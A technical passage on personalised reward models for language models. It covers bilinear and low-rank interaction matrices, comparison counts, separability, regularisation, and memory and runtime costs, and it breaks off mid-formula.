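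A model that uses type labels has no row for a type missing from the data, whereas one that uses descriptive features can add up the rows for a new combination of features. For example, it can add the rows for "scientist" and "second-language reader" even if the data contain only native-speaking scientists and children reading in a second language. However, there is no data to confirm that the sum is right for that combination.

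### Recommending news and choosing pairs

Recommender systems used the same formula well before RLHF did. In *Personalized Recommendation on Dynamic Content Using Predictive Bilinear Models*, Chu and Park (2009) wanted to choose articles for Yahoo!'s front page, where most stories lasted only hours. In the test data, 40% of the people who clicked had no earlier clicks on record, so methods that rely on a user's past ratings had little data to use. Chu and Park scored article z for user x as xᵀWz, with 1,193 user features and 83 article features, and interpreted Wᵀx as the user's preferences over article characteristics. They fitted W to about 40 million views and clicks.

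The data were clicks on single articles, so the additive user term did not cancel. The model included an offset for each user because some people click on far more articles than others. The offset changes a person's predicted click rate but not the ranking of articles for that person.

On about 600,000 later clicks, the model ranked the clicked article first 13.45% of the time, a relative gain of 8% over the 12.47% achieved by showing everyone the most popular article. Sorting users into five segments with similar preferences achieved 13.08%, so much of the benefit didn't need individual weights. Most of the predictive power came from information about what everyone likes, which a personal reward also needs. Without the article's current click rate as a feature, the bilinear model's figure dropped to 9.08%, well below that of the popularity ranking.

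*Bilinear Bandits with Low-rank Structure* (Jun, Willett and colleagues, 2019) applies the formula to bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action, observes a noisy reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Here an action is a pair, such as a drug and a protein to test together, and the expected reward is xᵀΘz. Jun and colleagues note that one member of the pair could be a user whom the algorithm doesn't choose, represented by either an indicator or a list of features. They also show that treating all the products as inputs to one linear model ignores any simple structure in Θ, whereas their algorithm exploits its low rank. Lee and colleagues borrow part of this technique, but their data are harder to learn from because the comparisons are already fixed and each one shows only which response won.

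### Users who look the same on paper

The bilinear form rests on strong assumptions about people, and the experiments by Lee and colleagues don't test them, because the simulated choices come from a bilinear model. This is also true of their experiment with PersonalLLM, a benchmark in which ten reward models score responses by eight language models. The prompts and responses are real, but the user contexts are random numbers and Lee and colleagues constructed the matrix Θ themselves.

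One limitation is that users with the same x get the same reward. If x records only whether someone is a scientist, all scientists share one weight vector, and the problems with a single reward return within that group. For example, the model can't account for some scientists liking equations and others hating them.

Adding more user features divides the group further. If every user has their own indicator, a user's row depends only on that user's comparisons, and the model no longer uses other people's data to estimate it. A compromise is to let each person's weights be Θᵀx + u, where u is a personal deviation drawn at random from some distribution. Economists call this a mixed logit model. It allows scientists to differ, but it can't identify which scientist likes equations until that person has made a few choices. It is also harder to fit, because the predicted probability becomes an average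 over all possible values of u. In 1976, McFadden judged direct numerical calculation practical only when few tastes vary.

Chu and Park's method assumes that user profiles are rich enough to translate into preferences, which they say in a footnote is easy to satisfy in practice. It was probably easier for them than for most developers of language models, because their profiles included about a thousand categories of past behaviour on Yahoo's sites. Records of annotators may contain little beyond age, gender and education, and how well these predict anyone's preferences is an open question.

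### When the context is missing

Someone has to record x, both for the people who supply comparisons and for the people who later use the model. Missing values need careful coding. In the star example, entering 0 for an unknown occupation would code the user as a child. Chu and Park avoided this problem for gender by giving each gender its own entry, so that "unknown" became (0, 0), which differs from the code for either gender.

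If the comparisons come with contexts but the later users are anonymous, Θ is still useful. The reward is linear in x, so its average over a population is

E[xᵀΘφ(s, a)] = x̄ᵀΘφ(s, a),

where x̄ is the average context of the people who send that prompt. Developers don't need to know who is asking, only what the audience looks like on average. For an audience with a proportion p of scientists, x̄ = (1, p), and the average gap between the plasma answer and the glowing ball is 3.5p − 0.5. The plasma answer is better on average if more than one user in seven is a scientist. If 95% of the comparisons come from scientists but only 10% of the eventual users are scientists, the gap changes from 2.8 to −0.15, and the glowing ball becomes the better choice. Lee and colleagues treat this as a second use of their model, with one response for everyone but an audience that may differ from the annotators.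 The average still relies on the assumption that rewards are on the same scale for different users.

### What the embedding leaves out

The model can represent disagreement between users only about things that φ measures. If two responses have the same embedding, d is zero and the model predicts that every user is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever Θ is. Suppose some users dislike a preachy tone and others find it reassuring. If φ doesn't distinguish preachy answers from neutral ones, the model can't represent this disagreement, whatever user features it has. The risk may be greater when φ comes from a reward model trained on pooled comparisons. A feature that half the annotators like and the other half dislike contributes nothing to a pooled fit, so training could discard information that is needed for a personal reward.

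In the PersonalLLM experiment, φ consists of the ten reward models' standardised scores. The simulated users can therefore differ in how much weight they give each score, but not in how much they value a quality that none of the scores reflects. Training φ together with Θ could fill such gaps, but the fitting problem would no longer be convex, and the proofs would no longer apply because they treat φ as fixed.

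The weight vector Θᵀx is also the same for every prompt, but a physicist who wants detail about stars may want a recipe to be short and plain. The model can capture this only if "detail in a science answer" and "detail in a recipe" are separate directions in φ. A language model's embedding depends on both the prompt and the response, so it may well separate them, but this isn't guaranteed. If it doesn't, the developer has to add products of topic and detail to φ.

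### Effects that are not straight lines

For a numerical feature such as age, each extra year changes a given weight by the same amount, so the formula can't describe a taste for simple wording that is strong in children, weak in adults and strong again in old age. Splitting age into bands solves this, and Chu and Park used ten. But ten bands need ten rows of Θ instead of one, and the model must learn each row from the people in that band.

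The effects of different user features also add up. If being a scientist adds 2 to the weight on detail and reading in a second language subtracts 1, the model adds 1 for a scientist who reads in a second language. But the language barrier may hardly matter to scientists, who already know the technical terms. Modelling this requires another entry in x that is 1 only for scientists who read in a second language. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs, so adding an entry for every pair would take Θ from 21 rows to 211, counting the constant. Many of the new rows would be for combinations that few annotators have.

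Response features have the same limitation, though here a small addition achieves a surprising amount. If φ contains only the length ℓ of a response, each user must prefer either the longest answer or the shortest. Suppose that a user's ideal length is in fact L(x) = xᵀb, and that the reward falls with the squared distance from it:

R = −(ℓ − L(x))² = −ℓ² + 2L(x)ℓ − L(x)².

The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The term −ℓ² is the same for all users, so it belongs to the constant's row. The middle term is a sum of products of user features with ℓ. Adding ℓ² to φ is therefore enough to give every user a different ideal length within an ordinary bilinear model. This assumes that missing the ideal length by a given amount lowers the reward equally for every user. Letting that penalty vary between users would require ℓ² to interact with the other user features, and products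 of pairs of user features to interact with ℓ.

McFadden notes that a weighted sum of suitable non-linear features can approximate any smooth utility function, so linearity in the weights is not much of a restriction by itself. The difficulty is choosing the features. Makinoshima (2024) observes that specifying linear utilities has depended heavily on the modeller's expertise, and that although they are easy to explain and estimate, they cannot fully express the complicated choices people make.

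A neural network that takes x and φ as inputs could find the interactions without the modeller listing them. But fitting it would no longer be a convex problem, and each user would no longer have a single weight vector to inspect. It would also need enough comparisons to tell a real interaction from chance, and even the plain bilinear model already has a weight to fit for every pair of features.

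## What the full interaction matrix costs in comparisons, memory and time

A bilinear model has one weight for every pair of a user feature and a response feature. With 50 user features, including the constant, and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the interaction matrix Θ has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 entries. A shared linear reward on the same embedding has 4,096 weights. Ten age bands, thirty countries and six levels of education already make 46 user features.

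Lee and colleagues describe this growth as a substantial computational challenge. Some calculations with Θ are very large, but a developer will probably run out of comparisons and people to make them long before running out of memory.

### Embedding widths in real reward models

A width of 4,096 is typical today. *PerSPL* (2026) fits personal rewards on top of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model with about eight billion parameters, and takes a vector of 4,096 numbers from it for each response. In a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), this model had the highest average score of the models that output a single number. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) lists eight open reward models with widths from 1,024 to 6,144, all of which compute the score as a weighted sum of the embedding. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun gives widths for some larger language models.

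| Language model | Embedding width | Entries in Θ with 50 user features |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1,024 | 51,200 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 2,048 | 102,400 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 153,600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 204,800 |
| InternLM2 20B | 6,144 | 307,200 |
| LLaMA 70B | 8,192 | 409,600 |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 614,400 |

Adding user features takes just as many resources. Twenty yes-or-no features and all their pairs would need 211 rows, or about 864,000 weights at a width of 4,096.

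Changing only these final weights can have a large effect on what a reward model prefers. *HARVE*, a method that edits only these weights, raised by 21 percentage points the share of pairs in which a good response beat a flawed one, in the categories it targeted. This is some evidence that giving users different final weights could matter in practice, even with a fixed embedding.

### How the error falls with more comparisons

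The bilinear model is a logistic regression with d_x d_φ coefficients, one for each product xᵢdⱼ of a user feature xᵢ and an entry dⱼ of the embedding difference. Results about a shared linear reward therefore apply to it, with the vector z of these products as the input and d_x d_φ in place of the embedding width.

Zhu and colleagues prove such a result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate for a reward with k weights satisfies

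√(average squared error in the reward gap) ≤ (C/γ) √[(k + log(1/δ))/n],

where the average is over the n pairs in the dataset and C is a fixed constant. The number γ depends on the largest reward that the model allows. The term log(1/δ) hardly matters here, because for δ = 1% it adds 4.6 to 204,800. The error bound for the full matrix is therefore of order √(d_x d_φ/n).

| Comparisons | √(k/n), shared reward | √(k/n), full matrix |
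|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

An error of 1.43 in a reward gap can turn an even chance into a predicted 81%. The full matrix needs 50 times as many comparisons as the shared reward for the same bound, and halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. These figures are useful for comparing the two models but not for predicting the actual error, because they leave out C/γ. The factor 1/γ is about 5 when the largest allowed reward is 1, and about 150 when the largest allowed reward is 5.

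The factor of 50 is easiest to understand when x only records which of 50 equally common types a user belongs to. The model then learns each row of Θ from n/50 comparisons, with an error of order √(4,096 ÷ (n/50)), which equals √(204,800/n).

Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of k features, no method can improve on the √(k/n) rate by more than a constant factor. Doing better requires an assumption about Θ, such as that it has rank 3, which would leave 12,429 free parameters.

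### What the coverage factor means

The bound above concerns the pairs that people compared. The model will later choose responses for other users, and the best response for them may look quite unlike anything in the data. For a cautious policy that avoids responses with poorly known rewards, Zhu and colleagues bound the sub-optimality gap, which is the expected reward lost compared with the best possible policy. Their bound is the same error rate multiplied by a coverage factor,

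‖Σ^(−1/2)(z* − v)‖.

Here Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons, and z* is the average of the products xᵢφⱼ when every user gets the best response. The vector v is a fixed reference point, such as the products for a typical response. Without v, an entry that equals 1 for every response could make the factor infinite, even though that entry doesn't affect which response is best.

Along a single direction, the factor is the distance from the reference point to the best responses, divided by the typical difference between the responses that people compared. It is small if the data contain many large differences in that direction. If the data contain no differences in that direction, the factor is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

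Coverage is harder to achieve for products of features than for the features themselves. Suppose that chemists make 1% of the comparisons, and that in 1% of pairs exactly one response contains a structural formula. If pairs are assigned at random, a chemist judges such a pair in only 0.01% of comparisons, or ten out of 100,000. Ignoring correlations with other features, the coverage factor for chemists' taste for structural formulas is 1/√0.0001 = 100, compared with 10 for a taste for them shared by all users.

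### Fewer comparisons than weights

A dataset of 100,000 comparisons can't determine all 204,800 free entries of Θ. Each comparison depends on Θ only through the single number xᵀΘd, so the dataset constrains at most 100,000 independent combinations of entries. That leaves at least 104,800 independent ways to change Θ without changing any prediction for those comparisons.

In the star example, suppose the only data come from the scientist, with x = (1, 1), comparing the plasma answer with the glowing-ball answer, which differ by d = (1, −1). Adding 7 to both entries in the constant's row doesn't change the scientist's predicted choice, because the two additions cancel. But if a child compares two equally simple answers that differ by 1 in detail, the same change raises the child's predicted chance of choosing the more detailed one from 62% to 99.9%. More choices by the scientist between the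 same two answers wouldn't distinguish the two matrices.

In a dataset of this size, a shared reward has about 24 comparisons per weight, and the full matrix has about half a comparison per weight. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a version of the Skywork model trained on a much larger dataset of 40 million preference pairs, which would be 195 for each entry of Θ. Chu and Park had about 400 views and clicks for each of the 99,000 weights in their news recommender. But preference pairs are useful for fitting Θ only if they include the context of the person who made each choice.

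The problem can also be easier than the raw count of weights suggests. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie close to a low-dimensional surface. If 100 directions captured nearly all the differences between embeddings, a developer could keep only those and fit 5,000 weights instead of 204,800. But embeddings may differ only slightly along a direction that captures what users disagree about, and the developer would then discard it.

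### Perfectly separable data

Having too few comparisons also makes the standard estimate diverge. Let d be the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If some Θ makes xᵀΘd positive for every comparison, it predicts every observed choice correctly, and statisticians call the data separable. Doubling that Θ makes the observed choices even more probable.

If every gap is 1, multiplying Θ by 10 raises the probability of each observed choice from 73% to 99.995%. The likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, so no finite estimate maximises it.

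Separation is guaranteed when there are no more comparisons than weights and the vectors z are linearly independent. The equations xᵀΘd = 1, one for each comparison, then have a solution whatever people chose, so some Θ predicts every choice in the data correctly even if the choices were random.

Having slightly more comparisons than weights isn't enough either. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) studies logistic regression with many weights, many observations and normally distributed inputs. If the outcomes are coin flips, a finite estimate almost certainly exists when there are more than two observations per weight, and almost certainly doesn't when there are fewer. For 204,800 weights, the threshold is 409,600 comparisons. The change is abrupt. In the paper's simulations with 4,000 balanced coin flips, the estimate existed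 in every run with fewer than 2,000 weights.

The threshold is higher when choices reflect real preferences, because predictable choices are easier to separate. If the true reward gaps have a standard deviation of 2, Candès and Sur's formula gives a limit of about 0.345 weights per comparison, so the full matrix would need about 590,000 comparisons. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result from normal to elliptical distributions, but products of user features and embedding differences needn't follow either, so these numbers are only a guide.

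Even a finite estimate can be poor when the number of weights is a sizeable fraction of the number of observations. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) discusses methods that correct the estimate in this case, but they only work when a finite estimate exists.

Part of Θ can diverge while the rest converges. Suppose a dataset of a million comparisons includes 2,000 from one rare type of user, and that type has its own row of 4,096 weights. The row has fewer comparisons than weights, so its data are separable, however many comparisons the other types supply.

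The simulations by Lee and colleagues seem to have this problem at their smallest sample size, 1,000 comparisons. In one setting, two thirds of the comparisons involve the same two responses. Each of the other eight responses appears in about 37 comparisons, and the model has to learn 20 weights for it. Even if the outcomes were coin flips, a finite estimate would need about 40 comparisons. The unrestricted estimate that they use as a baseline therefore often has no finite value at that size. It should have one at 10,000 comparisons, when each of the eight responses appears about 370 times.

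Software may not warn the developer about this. An optimiser stops after a set number of steps or when progress becomes slow, and returns finite weights. Their size depends on when it stopped, so the model's confidence in its predictions is unreliable.

### Too few people

The number of distinct users imposes a separate limit. If K people supply all the comparisons, the data depend on Θ only through those K people's weight vectors Θᵀx. Suppose that K is smaller than the number of user features. There is then a non-zero vector c that is perpendicular to every observed context. Take any vector h of response weights and replace Θ by Θ + chᵀ. Each observed user's weight vector becomes

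(Θ + chᵀ)ᵀx = Θᵀx + h(cᵀx) = Θᵀx,

because cᵀx = 0. All predictions for those users stay the same, however many comparisons each of them makes. A new user with cᵀx ≠ 0 could have almost any weight vector at all.

OpenAI's data for InstructGPT would have had this problem. The rankings produce up to 1.2 million pairs, several times the number of entries in Θ, but they came from only about 40 contractors. With 50 user features, the data would leave at least 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 independent combinations of entries undetermined.

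Even 1,000 people may not be enough if their contexts are too similar, because at least 50 of the contexts have to be linearly independent. Suppose that all the scientists in the data are over 40 and everyone else is 40 or younger. Adding any set of weights to the "scientist" row and subtracting it from the "over 40" row changes no predictions for the people in the data, but it does change the predictions for a scientist aged 25.

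Lee and colleagues assume that the average of zzᵀ over the population that supplies the data is invertible, which rules out all these cases. They show that if the contexts are independent of the prompts and responses, two simpler conditions are sufficient: the contexts vary in all d_x directions, and the embedding differences vary in all d_φ directions.

Independence between users and the response pairs they compare is important, and it may fail if people write their own prompts. If scientists only compare answers that differ in detail, and children only compare answers that differ in simplicity, the data can't be used to estimate how much scientists value simplicity, even though both user types and both features vary. Giving the same pairs to different kinds of people, or assigning pairs at random, avoids this problem.

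Just over 50 users are enough to identify Θ in theory, but a practical problem remains if people's true weights are Θᵀx + u, as in the mixed logit model. More comparisons from the same person measure that person's deviation u more precisely, but they don't average it out. Suppose the user features are normally distributed and we know everyone's weights exactly. If we estimate Θ by least squares from 60 people, predictions for a new user have an error variance more than five times the variance of u. With 500 people, the error variance is about a tenth of the variance of u. The bound of order √(d_x d_φ/n) doesn't include this error, because it assumes that the bilinear model is exactly right.

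### What ridge regularisation buys and what it biases

Ridge regularisation adds a penalty for large weights. Instead of the log-likelihood ℓ(Θ), the developer maximises

ℓ(Θ) − (λ/2) × (sum of the squared entries of Θ),

where λ is a positive number. For any such λ there is exactly one solution, and it is finite, even if the data are separable or there are more weights than comparisons. The fitting problem also stays convex.

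At the solution, the gradient is zero, which gives

Θ = (1/λ) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) xᵢdᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the choice in comparison i. The estimate is therefore a weighted sum of the tables xᵢdᵢᵀ from the data. Any change to Θ that no comparison could detect would only increase the penalty, so ridge regression leaves it out. This makes the answer unique without providing any evidence about the missing part. For instance, a new user whose context is perpendicular to all the observed contexts gets a weight of zero on everything, and the model predicts an even split on every pair.

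The drawback is that ridge regression biases the weights towards zero. If the data contain total information I about one direction of Θ, the estimate keeps roughly a fraction I/(I + λ) of the true weight in that direction. A comparison that is close to a toss-up, with a difference of 1 in that direction, contributes ¼ to I. With λ = 10, a taste that 1,000 such comparisons reveal keeps 96% of its strength, while one that only ten reveal keeps 20%.

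The shrinkage is therefore strongest for the interactions with the least data, which often involve minorities. In the earlier example, the chemists' liking for structural formulas would almost disappear. Some shrinkage is sensible, because an estimate from ten comparisons is mostly noise. But chemists may still have unusual tastes even if the fitted model gives them nearly the same reward as everyone else.

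If the penalty applies equally to every row, all users' weights shrink towards zero, and the model's predictions become less confident even about things everybody likes. A lighter penalty on the constant's row shrinks them towards the shared baseline instead, which is usually a better guess when little is known about a user.

The units of the user features also affect the result. Measuring age in decades instead of years makes the corresponding weights ten times larger and their penalty a hundred times larger, so developers usually rescale the features first to have similar variances.

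Developers usually choose λ by fitting the model with several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out choices. If the model needs to predict the choices of new users, they should hold out every comparison from some people. Holding out random comparisons would test the model on people whose other choices it has already learned from, so the chosen λ could be too small.

Even small models with plenty of data can include a light penalty. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) uses λ = 0.001 in a simulation with five-dimensional context and action features and 100,000 comparisons from 10, 50 or 100 users.

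Zhu and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector instead of penalising it, which also guarantees a finite estimate. But if the data are separable, its length reaches the limit, so the size of the rewards depends on the limit the developer chose.

### Storing and fitting the matrix is cheap

In single precision, which uses four bytes per number, Θ takes up 0.8 MB. The eight-billion-parameter language model that produces the embedding is about 40,000 times larger in the same format.

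Fitting Θ by gradient steps also takes little computation. Computing xᵀΘd and updating Θ takes about 820,000 additions and multiplications per comparison. A language model with eight billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations to process each token, so a full pass over 100,000 comparisons takes about as much arithmetic as that model uses for five tokens.

This assumes the embedding is fixed, so the developer can compute it once and save it. *PerSPL* does this with prompts and responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Saving the embedding differences for 100,000 comparisons takes 1.6 GB.

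Standard logistic regression software may require storing all 204,800 products for every comparison, which would take 82 GB in single precision. Multiplying Θ by d first and then by x gives the same reward gap without storing those products.

Using the fitted model takes hardly more computation than using a shared reward. The system computes Θᵀx once for each user, and scoring a response then takes 4,096 multiplications, the same as with a shared reward.

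### Where memory and time run out

Most of the memory is needed to measure how uncertain the estimate is. A cautious policy uses a confidence set to avoid responses with poorly known rewards, and computing that set requires the matrix Σ. Σ has one row and one column for every entry of Θ, so it has 204,800² entries, or about 42 billion. At eight bytes each, they take up 335 GB. The equivalent matrix for a shared reward on the same embedding takes up only 134 MB.

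Σ is symmetric, so only half of it needs to be stored, but 168 GB is still more memory than most single machines have. With GPT-3's embedding, the full matrix would take 3 TB.

The policy also has to invert Σ or, more efficiently, factorise it into triangular matrices. Factorising takes about k³/3 multiplications and as many additions for k weights, or about 2.9 × 10¹⁵ of each for 204,800 weights. Doubling the number of user features would require four times the memory and eight times the factorisation time. Methods that fit Θ using a full matrix of second derivatives, such as Newton's method, have the same problem. L-BFGS, which Lee and colleagues suggest for the unrestricted fit, avoids it by storing information from only a few recent steps and gradients.

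These requirements are large but can be met. A machine that sustains a trillion operations per second would finish the factorisation in under two hours if the matrix fits in memory. Computing the embeddings by running the language model on 200,000 responses of 500 tokens each takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, several hundred times as many as the factorisation, although in lower precision and on hardware designed for that work. Anyone who has the computing resources for the embeddings can probably run one factorisation too.

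Lee and colleagues note that if the contexts are independent of the prompts and responses, the population version of Σ is the Kronecker product of a 50 × 50 matrix for the users and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for the embedding differences. Storing and inverting these two matrices separately takes about 134 MB, compared with 335 GB for the full Σ.

But the Kronecker shortcut can hide a shortage of data. With 100,000 comparisons, the actual Σ contains no information about more than half of the directions, but the Kronecker product can make all of them look covered. When there are fewer comparisons than weights, a safer alternative is to add a ridge penalty and work with a table that has one row and one column per comparison, which gives the same answer as the full calculation. For 100,000 comparisons, that table takes 80 GB.

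The size of Θ is therefore a computational problem for exact confidence sets, but not for fitting the reward. A larger computer also wouldn't help a developer with 100,000 comparisons determine the missing entries.

### The published runtimes

Lee and colleagues report how long their simulations take with 10,000 comparisons and a rank of 3. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

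| User features | Response features | Time (seconds) | Entries in Θ | Seconds per 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 51.9 | 900 | 58 |
| 30 | 50 | 83.6 | 1,500 | 56 |
| 50 | 50 | 152.7 | 2,500 | 61 |
| 100 | 30 | 179.0 | 3,000 | 60 |
| 100 | 50 | 251.3 | 5,000 | 50 |

The running time is roughly proportional to the number of entries in Θ. Each time in the table covers the whole experiment, including data preparation and all the methods compared, two of which use the unrestricted matrix. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the low-rank method is faster than the others, or by how much.

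The sizes are also much smaller than those of real embeddings. The widest response vector has 50 entries, compared with 1,024 for the smallest reward model in *HARVE* and 4,096 for the Skywork model. The largest Θ in the table has 5,000 entries, about a fortieth of 204,800.

There is little reason to expect the trend to continue in a straight line, which would put the full-sized matrix at about three hours. With 5,000 entries, Σ takes up 200 MB, and a modern computer can factorise it in about a second, a small part of the 251-second total. With 204,800 entries, factorising it takes about 69,000 times as long.

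## Estimating a low-rank interaction matrix

The full matrix lets every user feature have a separate effect on every entry of the embedding, but people probably don't differ in 204,800 unrelated ways. A few tastes, such as a liking for technical detail or for short answers, may account for most disagreements. Age, education and occupation would then affect preferences only through those tastes. Lee and colleagues express this idea by assuming that Θ has a low rank r, so all users' weight vectors lie in an r-dimensional space.

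The paper supports its assumption that Θ is low-rank by citing earlier findings that a few hidden factors often govern how preferences vary. But one of the cited works introduced LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a language model with low-rank changes to its weights, and is not evidence about how people differ. The paper's experiments can't test the assumption either, because they use simulated users whose preferences already follow a low-rank Θ.

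### Shared scores and personal weights

Any matrix of rank r has the form Θ = UVᵀ. U has a row for each user feature, V has a row for each entry of the embedding, and both have r columns. The reward becomes

R(x, s, a) = (Uᵀx)ᵀ(Vᵀφ(s, a)).

V turns the 4,096 numbers of the embedding into r scores, called basis rewards, which are the same for every user. U turns a description of the user into r weights, one for each score.

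Suppose r = 2, with one score for technical detail and one for brevity, and let U be

| User feature | Weight on detail | Weight on brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Scientist | 1.5 | 0 |
| Second-language reader | −0.6 | 0.4 |

A long technical answer scores 1.0 for detail and 0.2 for brevity, and a short plain one scores 0.2 and 0.9. A scientist weights detail at 1.7 and brevity at 0.5, and picks the technical answer 73% of the time. A scientist who reads in a second language weights them at 1.1 and 0.9, and picks it 56% of the time. Someone who is not a scientist and reads in their first language picks it 45% of the time.

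With r = 1, the reward is (uᵀx)(vᵀφ), which is the reliability-parameter model. Users share one ordering of all responses and can differ only in how consistently they follow it or whether they reverse it. The shared baseline normally takes up one of the matrix's directions, so the rank must be at least two for everybody to value accuracy while disagreeing about length.

Fitted scores seldom have such clear meanings. For any invertible r × r matrix A, replacing U by UA and V by V(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves Θ unchanged, so we can't tell from the data whether the scores measure "detail" and "brevity" or two mixtures of them.

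### Counting the free parameters

U and V together contain r(d_x + d_φ) numbers. The choice of A accounts for r² of these, which leaves r(d_x + d_φ − r) free parameters. With 50 user features, 4,096 embedding entries and rank 5, there are 5 × 4,141 = 20,705 free parameters.

| Rank | Free parameters k | √(k/n) for 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,145 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 12,429 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 20,705 | 0.46 |
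| 10 | 41,360 | 0.64 |
| 50 (full) | 204,800 | 1.43 |

Nearly all the parameters are in V, so a rank-5 model has about as many parameters as five shared rewards, and extra user features add few more. With 211 rows instead of 50, a rank-5 matrix still has only 21,510 parameters, compared with 864,000 for the full matrix.

Low rank can also help small groups. Once other people's choices have determined V, the 2,000 comparisons from a rare type of user only have to determine five numbers instead of a separate row of 4,096. This works if the group's tastes are a mixture of the five shared scores.

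The number of annotators still limits the estimate. U still has 50 rows, so 40 annotators leave at least ten directions among the user features unobserved. This leaves 50 numbers undetermined instead of 40,960, but a new user who differs from the annotators in one of those directions could still have any mixture of the five tastes.

### Fitting the two factors

Lee and colleagues start from the usual likelihood and add the constraint that Θ has rank at most r. This makes the problem non-convex, because the average of two allowed matrices can have rank greater than r. For example, when r = 1, a matrix that links only age to detail is allowed, and so is one that links only education to brevity, but their average has rank two.

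Substituting UVᵀ for Θ builds the constraint into the formula. The quantity to minimise is then

−ℓ(UVᵀ)/n + ⅛‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The second term keeps the two factors at a similar size. Without it, U could be ten times larger and V ten times smaller with no effect on any prediction. The gradient for V would then be ten times larger and the gradient for U ten times smaller, so no single step size would suit both. The penalty doesn't favour any Θ over another, because every matrix has a balanced factorisation.

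This device comes from Zheng and Lafferty's (2016) *Convergence Analysis for Rectangular Matrix Completion Using Burer-Monteiro Factorization and Gradient Descent*. They study matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table from a few of its entries. Their proof needs the balancing term, but in their experiments the algorithm typically recovered the table without it.

The fitting procedure has four steps.

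1. Take an initial estimate Θ₀ and compute its singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Keep the r strongest, and give the square root of each strength to U and to V.
2. Move U a small step down the gradient, with V held fixed.
3. Move V a small step down the gradient, using the new U.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops improving.

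If G is the gradient of the likelihood with respect to Θ, the gradients with respect to U and V are GV and GᵀU. Both are zero when U and V are zero. Unlike ordinary logistic regression, the algorithm therefore can't start from zero, because it would never leave that point.

### Choosing the rank

To choose r, Lee and colleagues fit the model at several ranks and keep the one with the lowest value of

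−ℓ/n + 0.1 × (log n / n) × r(d_x + d_φ − r).

Each extra parameter therefore has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 0.1 log n, which is 1.15 with 100,000 comparisons. In the running example, moving from rank 5 to rank 6 adds 4,135 parameters, so the sixth direction has to raise the log-likelihood by about 4,760.

In simulations, this criterion reliably selects the true rank of 3 once there are enough comparisons. But the simulated matrix is diagonal with nonzero entries of 2, so three directions are equally strong and all others have zero strength. In real preferences, the strength of the directions is more likely to decline gradually from important to negligible, leaving no obvious rank to choose.

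The interaction matrix in the paper's main simulations has singular values that shrink quickly. Generating it with the published recipe at rank 3 gives values of about 6.0, 0.65 and 0.04. The first direction accounts for 99% of the sum of squares, so the simulated users differ almost entirely along that direction.

### The convex alternative

Fan, Gong and Zhu (2017), in *Generalized High-Dimensional Trace Regression via Nuclear Norm Regularization*, avoid the non-convex constraint. They minimise

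−ℓ(Θ)/n + λ‖Θ‖_N,

where the nuclear norm ‖Θ‖_N is the sum of the singular values. This problem is convex, so the solution doesn't depend on the starting point, and the developer chooses λ instead of a rank.

The nuclear norm penalty acts on singular values much as the lasso acts on regression coefficients. In the simplest case, it subtracts the same amount from each and replaces any negative result with zero. Subtracting 0.1 from 6.0, 0.65 and 0.04 gives 5.9, 0.55 and 0. Ridge regularisation would shrink all three without removing any, while a rank-2 constraint would leave the first two unchanged and set the third to zero. The nuclear norm therefore shrinks even the tastes it keeps, including the shared baseline unless the developer exempts that row from the penalty.

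Zheng and Lafferty object that the usual algorithms compute a singular value decomposition at every step, which is too slow for large matrices. The delay matters for a table of millions of customers and products, but Θ has only 50 rows. Decomposing it takes well under a billion operations, compared with about 80 billion for a single pass through 100,000 comparisons. Computing time is therefore a weak reason to prefer the non-convex method for a reward model of this shape.

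The nuclear norm of Θ equals the smallest value of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) over all ways of writing Θ as UVᵀ. Fitting the factors with a ridge penalty therefore has the same best solution as the convex problem, provided U and V have enough columns. A developer can use the convex fit to check whether gradient descent on the factors has stopped at a poor solution.

### What the estimation theorem promises

Lee and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted matrix satisfies

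‖Θ̂ − Θ‖ ≤ C₁ √[σ₁ r log((d_x + d_φ)/δ) / (σ_r n)],

where σ₁ and σ_r are the largest and smallest non-zero singular values of the true Θ, and n counts only the comparisons used for this step. The theorem assumes that

- choices follow the bilinear Bradley–Terry model, and Θ has exactly the rank r that the developer specifies;
- user contexts, embeddings and the matrix itself have bounded size;
- the products of user features and embedding differences vary in every direction;
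- the step size is a suitable constant divided by σ₁;
- the initial estimate is within c₂√σ_r of the truth.

The bound grows with the ratio σ₁/σ_r, so it is looser when some directions of taste are much weaker than others. In the simulations, this ratio is about 160 for the rank-3 matrix, which makes the bound 13 times larger than it would be if all three directions were equally strong.

The dimensions d_x and d_φ appear only inside a logarithm. At rank 5 and δ = 1%, r log((d_x + d_φ)/δ) is about 65, so the square root for 100,000 comparisons is 0.025 if the singular values are equal. That is small for a model with 20,705 unknown parameters, since each comparison gives only one yes-or-no answer.

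### Where the dimension is hidden

The explanation is in C₁. The formal version of the theorem shows that it contains the factor

B_x B_φ / (γλ_min),

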